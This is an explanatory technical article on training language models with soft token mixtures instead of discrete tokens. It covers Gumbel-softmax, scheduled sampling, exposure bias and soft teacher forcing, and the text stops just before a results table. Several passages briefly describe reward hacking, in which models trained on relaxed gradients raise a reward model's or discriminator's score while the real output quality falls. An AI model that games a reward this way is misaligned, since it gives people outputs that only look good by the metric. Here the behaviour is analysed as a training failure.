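# Do behaviors learned on relaxed token distributions carry over to discrete outputs?

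## Soft tokens, hard tokens and where they can disagree

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. It selects one token at each step, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. This selection makes training harder because neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a score would change if each of the network's parameters (its internal numbers) moved slightly, then moves them all in the direction that raises the score. A selected token can't change slightly, only switch to another token, so the selection provides no gradient to follow.

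Some training methods replace the selected token with a weighted mixture of tokens, say 70 percent "good" and 30 percent "fine". The network can process the mixture because it handles tokens as lists of numbers. Researchers call this replacement a relaxation. It substitutes a continuous quantity for a discrete choice so that gradients can pass through. The mixture is a soft token, and an ordinary vocabulary item is a hard token. People can't read a mixture, so the finished model outputs hard tokens, and what it learned on mixtures may or may not carry over. This uncertainty matters most for behavior that developers train with a reward, such as a friendly tone or the refusal of dangerous requests, because users see that behavior only in hard tokens.

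### How a language model generates text

A network computes with numbers, so each token first becomes a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix E, which has one row per token, selects that token's row, called its embedding. The embedding is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

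Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, describe the rest of the cycle in the same matrix form. The transformer, the stack of layers that does most of the work, turns the embeddings of all tokens so far into an output vector. Another matrix turns this vector into one score for every item in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits ℓᵢ, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

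pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

The sampling temperature T sets how random the choice of token is. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens these to 0.88 and 0.12, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.62 and 0.38.

Hard decoding then selects one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Sampling at temperature zero amounts to greedy decoding. The program appends the selected token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text as context.

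Models are first trained on existing text by teacher forcing, which means they predict each token from the correct tokens before it. When they generate text, they predict from their own earlier tokens, which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. An early mistake can put the model in a context unlike any it trained on, though researchers disagree about how much this harms the output.

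### Why a discrete choice blocks gradients

After this first stage, developers often build a reward model, a network that scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgment, and train the language model to raise the score. Backpropagation would be the natural tool for this. It works backwards from the score through every operation that produced it and multiplies the derivatives together.

Selecting a token breaks this product. Under greedy decoding with the same logits of 2 and 1, raising the lower logit to 1.3, or even to 1.9, doesn't change the output, so the reward stays the same and the derivative is zero. Once the lower logit passes 2, the output switches abruptly to the other token. The derivative of such a selection is zero everywhere except where the selected token changes, and there it is undefined (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, *The Concrete Distribution*, 2016).

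Under sampling, the average reward changes smoothly with the logits, and its gradient can be written exactly as a sum over all possible outputs. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) notes that computing this sum for even a single choice among n options requires n evaluations of the objective, which is impractical when the objective is a neural network. For text, the sum is infeasible to compute, since twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁹⁰ sequences.

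Policy gradient methods estimate the sum from samples. The model generates hard outputs, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the well-scored ones more likely:

gradient of the average reward = average of R(y) × ∇ log p(y)

Here y is a sampled output, R(y) its reward, p(y) the probability that the model gave it, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the parameters. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the estimate needs no derivative of R. R can therefore be anything that returns a number, and the model uses hard tokens in training, as it does in deployment. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but noisy. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) notes that the variance of the basic estimator grows in proportion to the dimension of the sampled vector, which makes training converge slowly.

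Relaxation can reduce the noise. If the reward model receives a mixture, backpropagation can run from the score to the parameters, and the derivative shows how the score would change with a little more weight on each token, including tokens that the model did not select. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, proposes this as a replacement for policy gradients in training language models on human preferences. The method lowers the noise but optimizes a different objective. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, explain that the relaxed gradient is an unbiased estimate for the relaxed objective but a biased one for the discrete objective that the developer cares about.

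### Soft tokens and how to draw them

The simplest soft token skips the choice and keeps the whole distribution. Its embedding is

e = Σᵢ pᵢEᵢ = pE

where Eᵢ is the embedding of token i. This is the same multiplication that looks up a hard token, with the probabilities p in place of the one-hot vector. Geometrically, the embeddings of hard tokens are fixed points, and soft tokens fill the region between them.

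A mixture of this kind contains no randomness: the same context always yields the same soft token, whereas sampling would yield different words on different runs. The Gumbel-softmax method puts the randomness back. Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues devised it independently. It rests on an older result about sampling. To draw a token with the right probabilities, one can add a random number gᵢ to each logit, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and take the largest total. All the chance then sits in the added noise, and the step that takes the largest total is the only obstacle left for a gradient. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax:

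yᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), with each uᵢ drawn evenly between 0 and 1

The relaxation temperature τ sets how close the soft token is to a hard one. As τ falls toward zero, y approaches a one-hot vector and its distribution approaches that of ordinary samples. As τ grows, the weights spread more evenly over the vocabulary.

Softmax preserves order, so the largest entry of y always belongs to the token that the noisy logits would have selected. Maddison and colleagues prove that, at every relaxation temperature τ, the largest entry therefore falls on each token with exactly that token's original probability. For example, if tokens A and B have equal logits and the noise puts B ahead by 0.5, B's weight in the soft token is 0.52 at τ = 5, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. The relaxation temperature thus changes the soft token that later computation receives,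 but not which token would be chosen at that step. It can still alter later choices, because the next logits depend on that soft token.

Unlike the relaxation temperature τ, the sampling temperature T changes each token's probability. Some programs make sampling more random by multiplying the Gumbel noise by T. Huijben and colleagues show that the soft tokens then behave as though the relaxation temperature were τ/T, so doubling T also makes the mixtures harder. In a mixture without noise, the softmax temperature acts as a relaxation temperature, and lowering it moves the mixture toward the greedy token rather than a sampled one.

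The gradient is again the obstacle to using a very low τ, which would seem to remove most of the trouble. Maddison and colleagues derive a threshold for this: with n options, the distribution of soft tokens has no peak among the mixtures once τ is at or below 1/(n − 1). The threshold is 1 for two tokens and about 0.00003 for a vocabulary of 32,000. In practice, τ is much higher than the second figure. Huijben and colleagues found that most users of the method either fix τ between 0.1 and 1.0 or anneal it, lowering it in steps during training from a value between 1 and 5 to one between 0.1 and 0.5. The derivative of a soft token with respect to the logits contains a factor of 1/τ, and at low temperatures it is close to zero for most draws and very large for the few in which two tokens nearly tie.

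The straight-through estimator takes a different route. It uses the hard token in the forward computation and the soft token's gradient in the backward one. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton and calls the estimator clearly biased. In the version that Nel combines with Gumbel-softmax, the token that the model passes on is

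z = h − sg(y) + y

where y is the soft token, h is the one-hot vector for its largest entry, and sg ("stop-gradient") marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as a constant. In the forward direction the two copies of y cancel and leave h, a hard token. In the backward direction h and sg(y) count as constants, and the gradient flows through the remaining y.

### Two tokens and one reward

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show how soft and hard tokens come apart. Let A have the embedding 0 and B the embedding 1, and let the reward for an embedding e be

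R(e) = 1 − 4(e − 1/2)²

The curve is an arch that rises from a score of 0 at each token, A and B, to a maximum of 1 at their even mixture, e = 1/2. A soft output can therefore reach the maximum score even though every hard output scores 0.

Gumbel-softmax samples fall between the two cases. With equal logits and τ = 1, B's weight e is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so e averages 1/2 and e² averages 1/3. The average of the reward, 4(e − e²), is therefore 4(1/2 − 1/3) = 2/3. At low temperatures, only near-ties between A and B leave a real mixture. The share of near-ties shrinks in proportion to τ, and the average reward is close to τ.

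| What the reward function receives | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Even mixture without noise | 1 |
| Gumbel-softmax sample, τ = 1 | 0.67 |
| Gumbel-softmax sample, τ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Gumbel-softmax sample, τ = 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Hard token, A or B | 0 |

Every row uses the same model, which has equal logits and would emit A half the time. Only the input to the reward function differs.

Training on these scores also changes the model. Suppose it starts out giving B a probability of 0.9. With hard tokens, the reward is 0 at any probability, so a policy gradient update is correctly zero. The noise-free mixture scores 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 and would score higher at a probability of 0.5, so relaxed training pushes the model toward 0.5. The reward rises during training, but the deployed model's reward stays at 0.

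The general point concerns averages. Relaxed training on plain mixtures scores R(Σᵢ pᵢEᵢ), the reward of an average. Deployment with sampling earns Σᵢ pᵢR(Eᵢ), the average reward. For every possible set of probabilities to give the same result both ways, R must be linear across the mixtures, and neural reward models are not. For a curved reward in one dimension, the usual second-order expansion around the average estimates the difference:

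average of R(e) ≈ R(average e) + ½ × R″ × variance of e

R″ is the curvature of the reward. In the example it is −8 and the variance at even odds is 1/4, so the correction is −1, which cancels the entire soft score. The correction shrinks with the variance, so relaxation is nearly harmless when the model is almost certain of each token. If the model gives B a probability of 0.99, the mixture scores only 0.04, close to the true score of 0. The error can be much larger when the model spreads its probability over several tokens.

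The effect also depends on the sign of the reward's curvature. An arch-shaped reward scores a mixture of tokens above the average of their individual scores, which keeps the model's probability spread across them. A valley-shaped reward scores the mixture below that average and pushes the model toward a single token, even where two tokens are equally good and a developer might want both. Something similar may happen in text generators that train against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated text from real text. Huijben and colleagues relay an argument that a high relaxation temperature pushes such a generator toward sharper distributions.

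Published experiments on a single binary variable resemble the arch example. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, minimized the average of (b − 0.45)², where b must be 0 or 1. The best solution is to set b to 0 every time. Unbiased gradient methods found it, but relaxed training settled on a random mixture of 0 and 1. Lowering the relaxation temperature was enough to fix this simple case. Andriyash, Vahdat and Macready (2018), in *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions*, used the same objective and found that the Gumbel-softmax gradient pointed the wrong way over a large interval of probabilities. They then trained a small generative model of handwritten digits whose objective has the same kind of curvature. Gumbel-softmax again left the model's internal variables more random than other methods did, and the model fitted the data less well.

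Other results are more encouraging. Jang and colleagues trained networks to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, using two hidden layers of twenty ten-way choices each. They trained with soft choices at a fixed τ of 1 and evaluated with hard ones. The test loss, which is lower when the network assigns a higher probability to the true lower half, was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, 59.7 with its straight-through version and 73.1 with the basic policy gradient. These figures compare training methods and do not measure the discretization gap, the difference in performance between a trained system run with soft choices and the same system run with hard ones. Still, the biased but less noisy gradients of the two Gumbel-softmax methods produced better hard networks than the unbiased policy gradient. None of these experiments involved a language model or a behavior such as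 honesty or refusal, and each choice had far fewer options than a vocabulary has tokens.

### Four places where mismatch can enter

A relaxation mismatch is any difference between what a model or its reward model receives in relaxed training and what it receives in deployment. When a language model is trained on a reward, a mismatch or its effect on what the model learns can arise from the model's own context, the reward model's input, the gradient or the decoder used in deployment.

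Errors can build up in the model's own context because each soft token becomes input for the next step, so the model continues from a point between words that does not occur in ordinary text. Gu, Im and Li (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding*, found that this "mixing error" accumulates from word to word and makes later words worse even at a small τ, especially in a model already trained on hard tokens. Large language models appear to tolerate mixtures better. According to *SofT-GRPO* (2025), they can process soft tokens without further training because these tokens stay within the region that the vocabulary's embeddings span. The same paper cautions that a model cannot use every point in that region equally well, and links this to cases where its reasoning degrades or becomes repetitive.

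Plain mixtures also lose information about which words belong together. Suppose a model answers "Yes, gladly" half the time and "No, sorry" the other half. With hard tokens, the second word always matches the first. A sequence of plain mixtures is half "Yes" and half "No" in the first position and half "gladly" and half "sorry" in the second, so it doesn't show that "Yes, sorry" never occurs.

The reward model's input raises a different difficulty, because mixtures need scores too. *Invertible Gaussian Reparameterization* (2019) stresses that relaxing the distribution is not enough and that the objective must also be extended to mixtures. The scores of hard tokens do not determine that extension. In the two-token example, a flat line at 0 agrees with the arch on both A and B but would not reward mixing them. A neural reward model can already score mixtures because it accepts any embedding,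 but training on real text does not ensure that those scores are sensible. Relaxed training can therefore lead to a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The model being trained drifts toward mixtures that score well but correspond to no good text.

In practice, the generator and the reward model also need matching vocabularies, as they have in Nel's method, so that one set of token weights can mix either model's embeddings. Some rewards are defined only for discrete outputs. A test suite that runs a model's code, for example, can't run a weighted mixture of tokens. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) deals with objectives of this kind. Image generation can avoid this problem when the networks that guide training take embeddings as input. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) uses this property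 to train generators of discrete visual tokens.

The straight-through estimator puts hard tokens back into both the context and the reward model's input, but the gradient stays relaxed. In the two-token example, the slope of the reward is +4 at A and −4 at B, so the gradient always favors moving toward the token the model didn't draw, even though switching would not increase the reward. The slope at a hard token describes how the reward changes for nearby mixtures, not what the reward is at another token. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind the estimator does not always hold, but report that the estimator still helped their translation models.

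The choice of decoder can change the result even after training. Suppose we add 0.2e to the reward, so that A scores 0 and B scores 0.2. The best mixture now puts a weight of 0.525 on B and scores 1.10. Greedy decoding from those probabilities always picks B and scores 0.2, the most any hard token can score. Sampling picks B only slightly more than half the time and scores 0.105 on average. But if the arch peaked nearer to B while A was the better token, greedy decoding would pick the worse token every time.

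Huijben and colleagues found in their review that researchers often don't report which decoder they used, and that those who do mostly chose the most probable option without noise. Butt and colleagues ran each of their trained models under six settings, with hard, soft and nearly hard tokens, each in a greedy and a sampled form. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects any figure for the discretization gap. In the tilted two-token example, the same trained model has a gap of 0.90 under greedy decoding and 1.00 under sampling.

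## Scheduled sampling and its differentiable version

An older version of the problem is exposure bias, which arises in ordinary text prediction without any reward. In 2015 Google researchers proposed scheduled sampling, which mixes some of the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. Two years later another group made those tokens soft so that gradients could pass through them. The experiments mostly measured how closely outputs matched reference captions, translations or labels, and none tested honesty, refusal or similar behavior.

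### How errors compound

The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest method, behavior cloning, records the expert's decisions and trains the program to predict each one from the situation in which the expert made it. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that teacher forcing is behavior cloning with the prefix as the situation and the next token as the decision. This lets them borrow a known bound on the total error over a text of N tokens:

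Nε ≤ total error ≤ N²ε

ε is the model's average error per token on correct prefixes, while the total error is what the model accumulates on its own prefixes. The lower limit applies if mistakes have no effect on later tokens. The upper limit applies if the model never recovers from a mistake, since a mistake can occur at any of N positions, with a probability of about ε at each, and can make up to N tokens wrong. With ε = 0.001, a text of 100 tokens contains on average 0.1 wrong tokens if mistakes don't affect later tokens, and 4.9 if every token after the first mistake is wrong. At 200 tokens the averages are 0.2 and 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong tokens in the second case.

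The bound assumes an error measure that is never smaller than the rate of wrong decisions. The total reaches the bound only when mistakes have lasting consequences. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that quadratic growth can occur in an environment with just three states. Growth can be linear if the environment is recoverable, meaning that one wrong decision reduces future reward by only a small, fixed amount when the expert then takes over. To benefit from recoverability, the learner needs an expert who helps during training. In the DAgger algorithm, the learner acts, the expert gives the right decision for every situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those decisions.

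A collection of texts shows how authors continued their own sentences, but not how they would have continued a model's faulty ones.

### Training on the model's own tokens

Scheduled sampling uses the original text as a substitute for the missing expert. In the version that Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced, the training program goes through each sentence from left to right and repeats these steps:

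1. Compute the model's probabilities for the next token from the current prefix.
2. Add the loss for the correct next token, whatever the prefix contains.
3. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability q.
4. On heads, append the correct token to the prefix. On tails, append the model's own token, either a sampled one or the most probable one.

At q = 1 this is teacher forcing, and at q = 0 the model is fed only its own tokens. An untrained model's tokens are nearly random, so q starts high and falls during training. Bengio and colleagues propose schedules such as q = k/(k + exp(i/k)), where i counts training steps and k sets how fast q falls. They flipped a coin for each token because flipping once per sentence gave much worse results.

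They first tested the method on image captions, using BLEU-4, a score out of 100 for how many word sequences an output shares with human references. Scheduled sampling raised the score from 28.8 to 30.6 and contributed to their winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Training only on the model's own tokens gave 11.2. A control that inserted random words instead of the model's own scored 29.2, so some of the gain may come from training on imperfect prefixes of any kind.

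Their speech recognition experiment shows the mismatch more clearly. The task was to label each short frame of a recording. A teacher-forced model mislabeled 15.0 percent of validation frames when it received the correct previous labels, but 46.0 percent of test frames when it had to use its own. Scheduled sampling with a low q raised the first error rate to 34.3 percent and lowered the second to 34.5 percent. Neighboring frames often share a label, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that the teacher-forced model relied too much on previous labels and too little on the sound.

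### Huszár's objection

A training objective is consistent if its best solution is the true distribution of the data, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proves that scheduled sampling is inconsistent. For sequences of two tokens, its objective is to minimize

KL(P₁ ‖ Q₁) + q × average of KL(P₂|₁ ‖ Q₂|₁) + (1 − q) × average of KL(P₂ ‖ Q₂|₁)

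P is the data's distribution and Q is the model's. P₁ is the distribution of the first token, P₂|₁ of the second token given the first, and P₂ of the second token regardless of the first. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions match. The q term averages over correct first tokens and trains the model to learn how the second token depends on the first. The (1 − q) term averages over the model's own first tokens, which are independent of the correct second token, so it is lowest when the model ignores the first token.

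In the earlier example of "Yes, gladly" and "No, sorry", suppose the correct answer is "Yes, gladly", but the training program replaces "Yes" with the model's own "No". The target is still "gladly", so the model learns to write "No, gladly". If the model predicts the first word with the right probabilities, the best solution at q = 0.5 puts "gladly" after "No" a quarter of the time. As q approaches 0, this share rises to half, and the second word no longer depends on the first. Scheduled sampling then loses the same information as plain mixtures, even though it uses hard tokens.

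Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model toward memorizing which tokens are common at each position, with little dependence on the preceding tokens. Such a model would recover well from mistakes because earlier tokens barely affect its predictions. He speculates that the captioning results were good because training stopped before the model reached this solution. His proof covers the version that inserts sampled tokens. He considers the version that inserts the most probable token harder to analyze but expects it to have the same problem.

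### Softening the inserted token

Scheduled sampling also handles credit assignment poorly. Bengio and colleagues did not pass gradients through the model's own tokens and left this for future work. In *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017) illustrate the consequence with a model that should produce "The cat purrs" but produces "The dog barks". Scheduled sampling makes "purrs" more likely after "dog", although the error to correct is "dog".

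The cause is again the discrete choice, which makes the loss discontinuous. Raising the score for "cat" doesn't change the loss on the third word until "cat" overtakes "dog", when the loss jumps. Before then, the loss can't be used to tell that "cat" would be better.

Goyal and colleagues replace the inserted word's embedding with a mixture:

ē = Σ e(y) × exp(α s(y)) / Σ exp(α s(y′))

Here e(y) is the embedding of word y, s(y) is its score, and the sums run over the vocabulary. Goyal and colleagues call this a peaked softmax. The sharpness α equals 1/τ, where τ is the relaxation temperature. If two words score 2 and 1, α = 5 gives the higher-scoring word a weight of 0.993. The loss now changes smoothly as "cat" overtakes "dog", and the gradient can reach the earlier decision. At very high α, however, the loss approaches the original one, with its jumps. Goyal and colleagues either fixed α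 at a value chosen on validation data or annealed it, changing it exponentially from one pass through the data to the next. A second version uses Gumbel-softmax samples instead. For its final output, the model still picks the most probable token at each step.

They trained small recurrent networks to find names in German text, with ten possible labels, and to translate German into English, with a vocabulary of 32,000. The table gives test scores, using F1 (a combined measure of missed and false finds) for names and BLEU for translation. "Greedy" and "sampled" refer to how training selected or approximated the inserted token.

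| Training method | Names, greedy | Names, sampled | Translation, greedy | Translation, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing (inserts no tokens) | 53.32 | 53.32 | 19.11 | 19.11 |
| Scheduled sampling, hard tokens | 54.83 | 54.60 | 19.85 | 19.69 |
| Soft tokens, fixed α | 55.88 | 56.25 | 20.28 | 19.69 |
| Soft tokens, annealed α | 56.33 | 54.20 | 20.18 | 20.60 |

Soft tokens beat hard ones in six of the eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The best soft model scored about 3 points higher than teacher forcing on named entity recognition and 1.5 higher on translation. Training on mixtures therefore improved hard outputs here. But Goyal and colleagues trained each model several times and reported only the run with the best validation score, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain was due to chance. The discretization gap is also unknown, because each model has only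 one score.

Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019), in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, tested both methods with five random seeds each and found no such advantage. On German-to-English translation, average BLEU was 27.41 for teacher forcing, 27.47 for scheduled sampling and 27.30 for the differentiable version, with standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.28. Their baseline was much stronger than Goyal and colleagues', and they applied the two methods to models already trained with teacher forcing, so the earlier gain may depend on a weak starting point.

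Xu and colleagues also identify a problem that softening can't fix. Scheduled sampling compares the model's sentence with the reference position by position, but a good translation may put the same words in a different order. Their method lets each reference word match any position in the output and scored 27.94. It uses the straight-through estimator, which had consistently beaten soft Gumbel-softmax tokens in their preliminary experiments.

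### When mixtures become the next input

Gu and colleagues had already chosen hard tokens for the forward computation so that errors from mixing would not accumulate. Their method, Gumbel-Greedy Decoding, resembles training on a reward. One translation model, the generator, learns to write sentences that a second, the discriminator, scores as highly probable. The generator starts as a copy of the discriminator and learns from gradients passed back through the discriminator's score. In the best version, the discriminator also trains, learning to tell the generator's sentences from human ones.

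The relaxation temperature still mattered because it shaped the gradient. Of four values between 0.005 and 5, 0.5 worked best. Smaller values made the gradient vanish, and at 5 performance fell sharply. Annealing the temperature did not help. With greedy decoding, Gumbel-Greedy Decoding beat teacher forcing in all four translation directions and a policy gradient method in three. From Czech to English, it scored 20.12 BLEU, compared with 18.90 for teacher forcing. Much of the gain disappeared under beam search, a decoder that keeps several candidate sentences and returns the most probable. With beam search, the Czech to English scores were 21.17 for Gumbel-Greedy Decoding and 21.20 for teacher forcing.

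The method also needed a term that rewards the generator for keeping its probabilities spread out. Without it, the generator kept optimizing the discriminator's score while its translations became much worse. This looks like an early case of reward hacking through a relaxed gradient. The discriminator received hard tokens, so mixed inputs can't explain the failure.

In *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of mixture. During training, their networks moved gradually from correct words to mixtures. When generating text, the networks worked better with exact word embeddings than with the mixtures they had trained on. Yuan, Feng and colleagues attribute this to slight differences between a mixture and any real word, which add up.

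Translation quality depended on the choice of mixture. On German-to-English translation, networks trained on full mixtures scored 27.84 BLEU, compared with 28.97 for teacher forcing. Thousands of unlikely words, each with a tiny weight, blur a full mixture. Sharpening the mixture with a lower temperature raised the score to 28.13. Removing every word whose probability fell too far below that of the most likely word raised it to 29.17, slightly above teacher forcing. English-to-Vietnamese results were similar, with 27.14 for full mixtures, 28.66 for teacher forcing and 28.70 for the trimmed mixtures. However, networks trained on full mixtures coped best when the researchers added random noise to the input embeddings.

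### The dispute over exposure bias

All these methods are based on the assumption that exposure bias does serious harm. One reason to think so was that the right half of a machine translation is usually worse than the left half, which the model writes first. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether accumulated errors explain this difference by training models to write from right to left. If they were the main cause, the left half should have become worse than the right. But the left half still scored higher in German-to-English translation, with 9.41 BLEU compared to 7.83.

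Wu and colleagues then gave the models the correct previous words during generation. In English-to-Chinese translation, this raised the score of the first half by 1.70 and the second by 2.64. A right-to-left model also gained more in the half it wrote later. The researchers conclude that errors accumulate but that earlier work overstated their role. The structure of the language mattered more. English sentences tend to begin with their more predictable part, while in Japanese the right half was easier whichever direction the model wrote in. Correct previous words also show the model which of several valid translations the reference uses, so the gains may overstate the harm from errors.

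In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared how a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles continued real text with how it continued its own. Real prefixes improved automatic scores for quality and diversity by only about 1 percent, and the improvement didn't grow noticeably as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human raters gave continuations of real 60-word prefixes 3.61 out of 5, and continuations of the model's own prefixes 3.59. Replacing 30 percent of a prefix with random words lowered scores by about 10 percent. But when the model continued from a shuffled prefix, its text improved as it went on, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. They acknowledge that a model could easily pass their test by ignoring its prefix. Huszár expects scheduled sampling to encourage similar behavior.

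*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) disputes the idea that teacher forcing causes exposure bias. The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the correct tokens before it, so maximizing that probability requires correct prefixes. Schmidt regards exposure bias as poor generalization to unseen sequences, and methods such as scheduled sampling as regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. On sentences from books, keeping 99 percent of the correct tokens reduced a plain language model's test loss from 53.01 to 52.90. In a model with an additional random code for each sentence, the loss fell from 52.66 to 52.60 with 99 percent correct tokens but rose to 52.89 with 90 percent. These figures fit Schmidt's account, but test loss is computed with correct prefixes, so it doesn't measure errors that accumulate during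 generation.

Arora and colleagues designed their measure to detect accumulating errors. They had GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia prompts for up to 512 tokens. At each position, they measured how far its probabilities diverged from those of an expert, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. They then compared the total with a baseline in which errors do not accumulate. The total grew almost quadratically with the length of the text. It exceeded the baseline by 61 percent under greedy decoding and 70 percent under beam search, but by 39 percent under sampling at a temperature of 1 and 25 percent at 1.2. The decoder does not affect the error on correct prefixes, so these differences reflect accumulation. Decoders with less excess error also produced less repetitive text. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's fit to real text,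 correlated almost perfectly with the error on correct prefixes (0.9997) but only loosely with the error during generation (0.40).

An excess of 61 percent is far from the worst case. If the model could not recover from any mistake, the total over hundreds of tokens could be hundreds of times the lower limit, but Arora and colleagues found about 1.6 times. This is compatible with a model that recovers from most mistakes. The expert is also a model, however, and its probabilities may be unreliable on GPT-2's more unusual passages. Arora and colleagues also found less accumulation under sampling, which He and colleagues mainly used, than under greedy decoding. Exposure bias seems to be real but modest in these models, and its size depends on the decoding method.

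### Newer theory and on-policy distillation

Recent theory has weakened the case that teacher forcing must make error grow quadratically with sequence length. The classic bound starts from the rate of wrong decisions, but language models train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the correct token. Foster and colleagues analyze this loss for a learner that can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert always makes the same decision in the same situation, error grows at most linearly with length when every step earns a reward, and does not grow when the total reward has a fixed range. Consulting the expert during training can't improve on this without further assumptions. If the expert's decisions are partly random, as human word choice presumably is, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though a condition similar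 to recoverability restores linear growth. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, error did not rise with length on a simulated walking task or an Atari game. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

Real models can't exactly represent the distribution that produced their data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies this case by comparing a learner's error with that of the best model in its class. Under next-token prediction, the ratio between the two errors grows with sequence length. A more robust version of next-token prediction can limit this growth to a roughly linear rate, but no objective of the same type can do better. The data contain enough information to avoid the growth, so the limit comes from the training method.

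On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch in prefixes by applying DAgger's idea to language models. A student model generates a text in hard tokens, then trains to match the next-token probabilities that a teacher, usually a stronger model, computes at every position of that text. Unlike targets from a fixed collection of texts, the teacher's probabilities can adapt to the student's mistakes. If the student has generated "The dog", the teacher can give "barks" a high probability, whereas scheduled sampling would still train the student to predict "purrs". This removes the cause of Huszár's inconsistency, provided that the teacher gives sensible probabilities for flawed prefixes. The student trains on soft targets, but its inputs are all hard tokens, as in deployment.

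The usual form of on-policy distillation does not pass gradients through the student's earlier choices. Differentiable scheduled sampling does, and the model no longer trains only on correct prefixes. But this introduces a different mismatch, because the model now trains on mixtures that it won't see in deployment. Whether the change helps overall depends on how much exposure bias there was to remove and how far the mixtures are from real tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that full mixtures did more harm than good, while the harm and benefit of trimmed ones were about equal.

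## Soft teacher forcing: fine-tuning on softened inputs

Yuan and colleagues replaced correct words with mixtures and gained little or nothing. A milder option is to keep the correct token and blend some of the model's own prediction into it. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab tested this at Google DeepMind in *Soft Teacher Forcing* (October 2026). They fine-tuned language models, which means training already capable models further on a specialized dataset. Each example contained a math question, a worked solution (a chain of thought) and a final answer. They used no reward and measured only how often a model's final answer exactly matched the correct one.

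### How the method works

For each example, the training program takes these steps:

1. Run the model once over the correct text and record its probabilities for every token of the solution and answer.
2. Turn each set of probabilities into a soft token.
3. Draw a random weight α between 0 and 1 and mix the soft token with the correct one.
4. Run the model again on the mixed embeddings and compute the usual loss for the correct next tokens.

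The question stays in hard tokens. At position i of the solution, the model receives the embedding

eᵢ = [α pᵢ + (1 − α) hᵢ] E

where hᵢ is the one-hot vector of the correct token and pᵢ is the distribution that the model predicted for that position from the correct tokens before it. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.6, an α of 0.5 leaves it with a weight of 0.8. Where the model is almost certain of the correct token, the input is nearly hard at any α. A variant keeps only the five most probable tokens in the soft part.

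The weight α comes from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which is U-shaped. About 41 percent of draws fall below 0.1 and another 41 percent above 0.9, so most inputs are almost entirely either the correct token or the model's prediction.

No gradient passes through the first run, so the soft tokens only change what the model reads, whereas in differentiable scheduled sampling they also carry gradients back to earlier choices. An earlier experiment suggests that blocking the gradient helps. Mihaylova and Martins (2019), in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*, used the same two runs on German-to-English translation, where teacher forcing scored 29.62 BLEU. Inserting full mixtures scored 29.32 with the gradient blocked and 27.60 with the gradient passing through both runs. With sharper mixtures, the gap widened to 29.25 against 23.29. Blocking the gradient also removes the incentive to produce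 mixtures that score well, which training created in the earlier two-token example.

The extra run makes training 42 percent slower. The finished model generates text by ordinary greedy decoding at no extra cost.

### Accuracy with hard tokens

The main tests used Gemma2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, and four sets of math problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MathQA and AQuA are multiple-choice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five training runs. The soft teacher forcing results are for the top-5 version.

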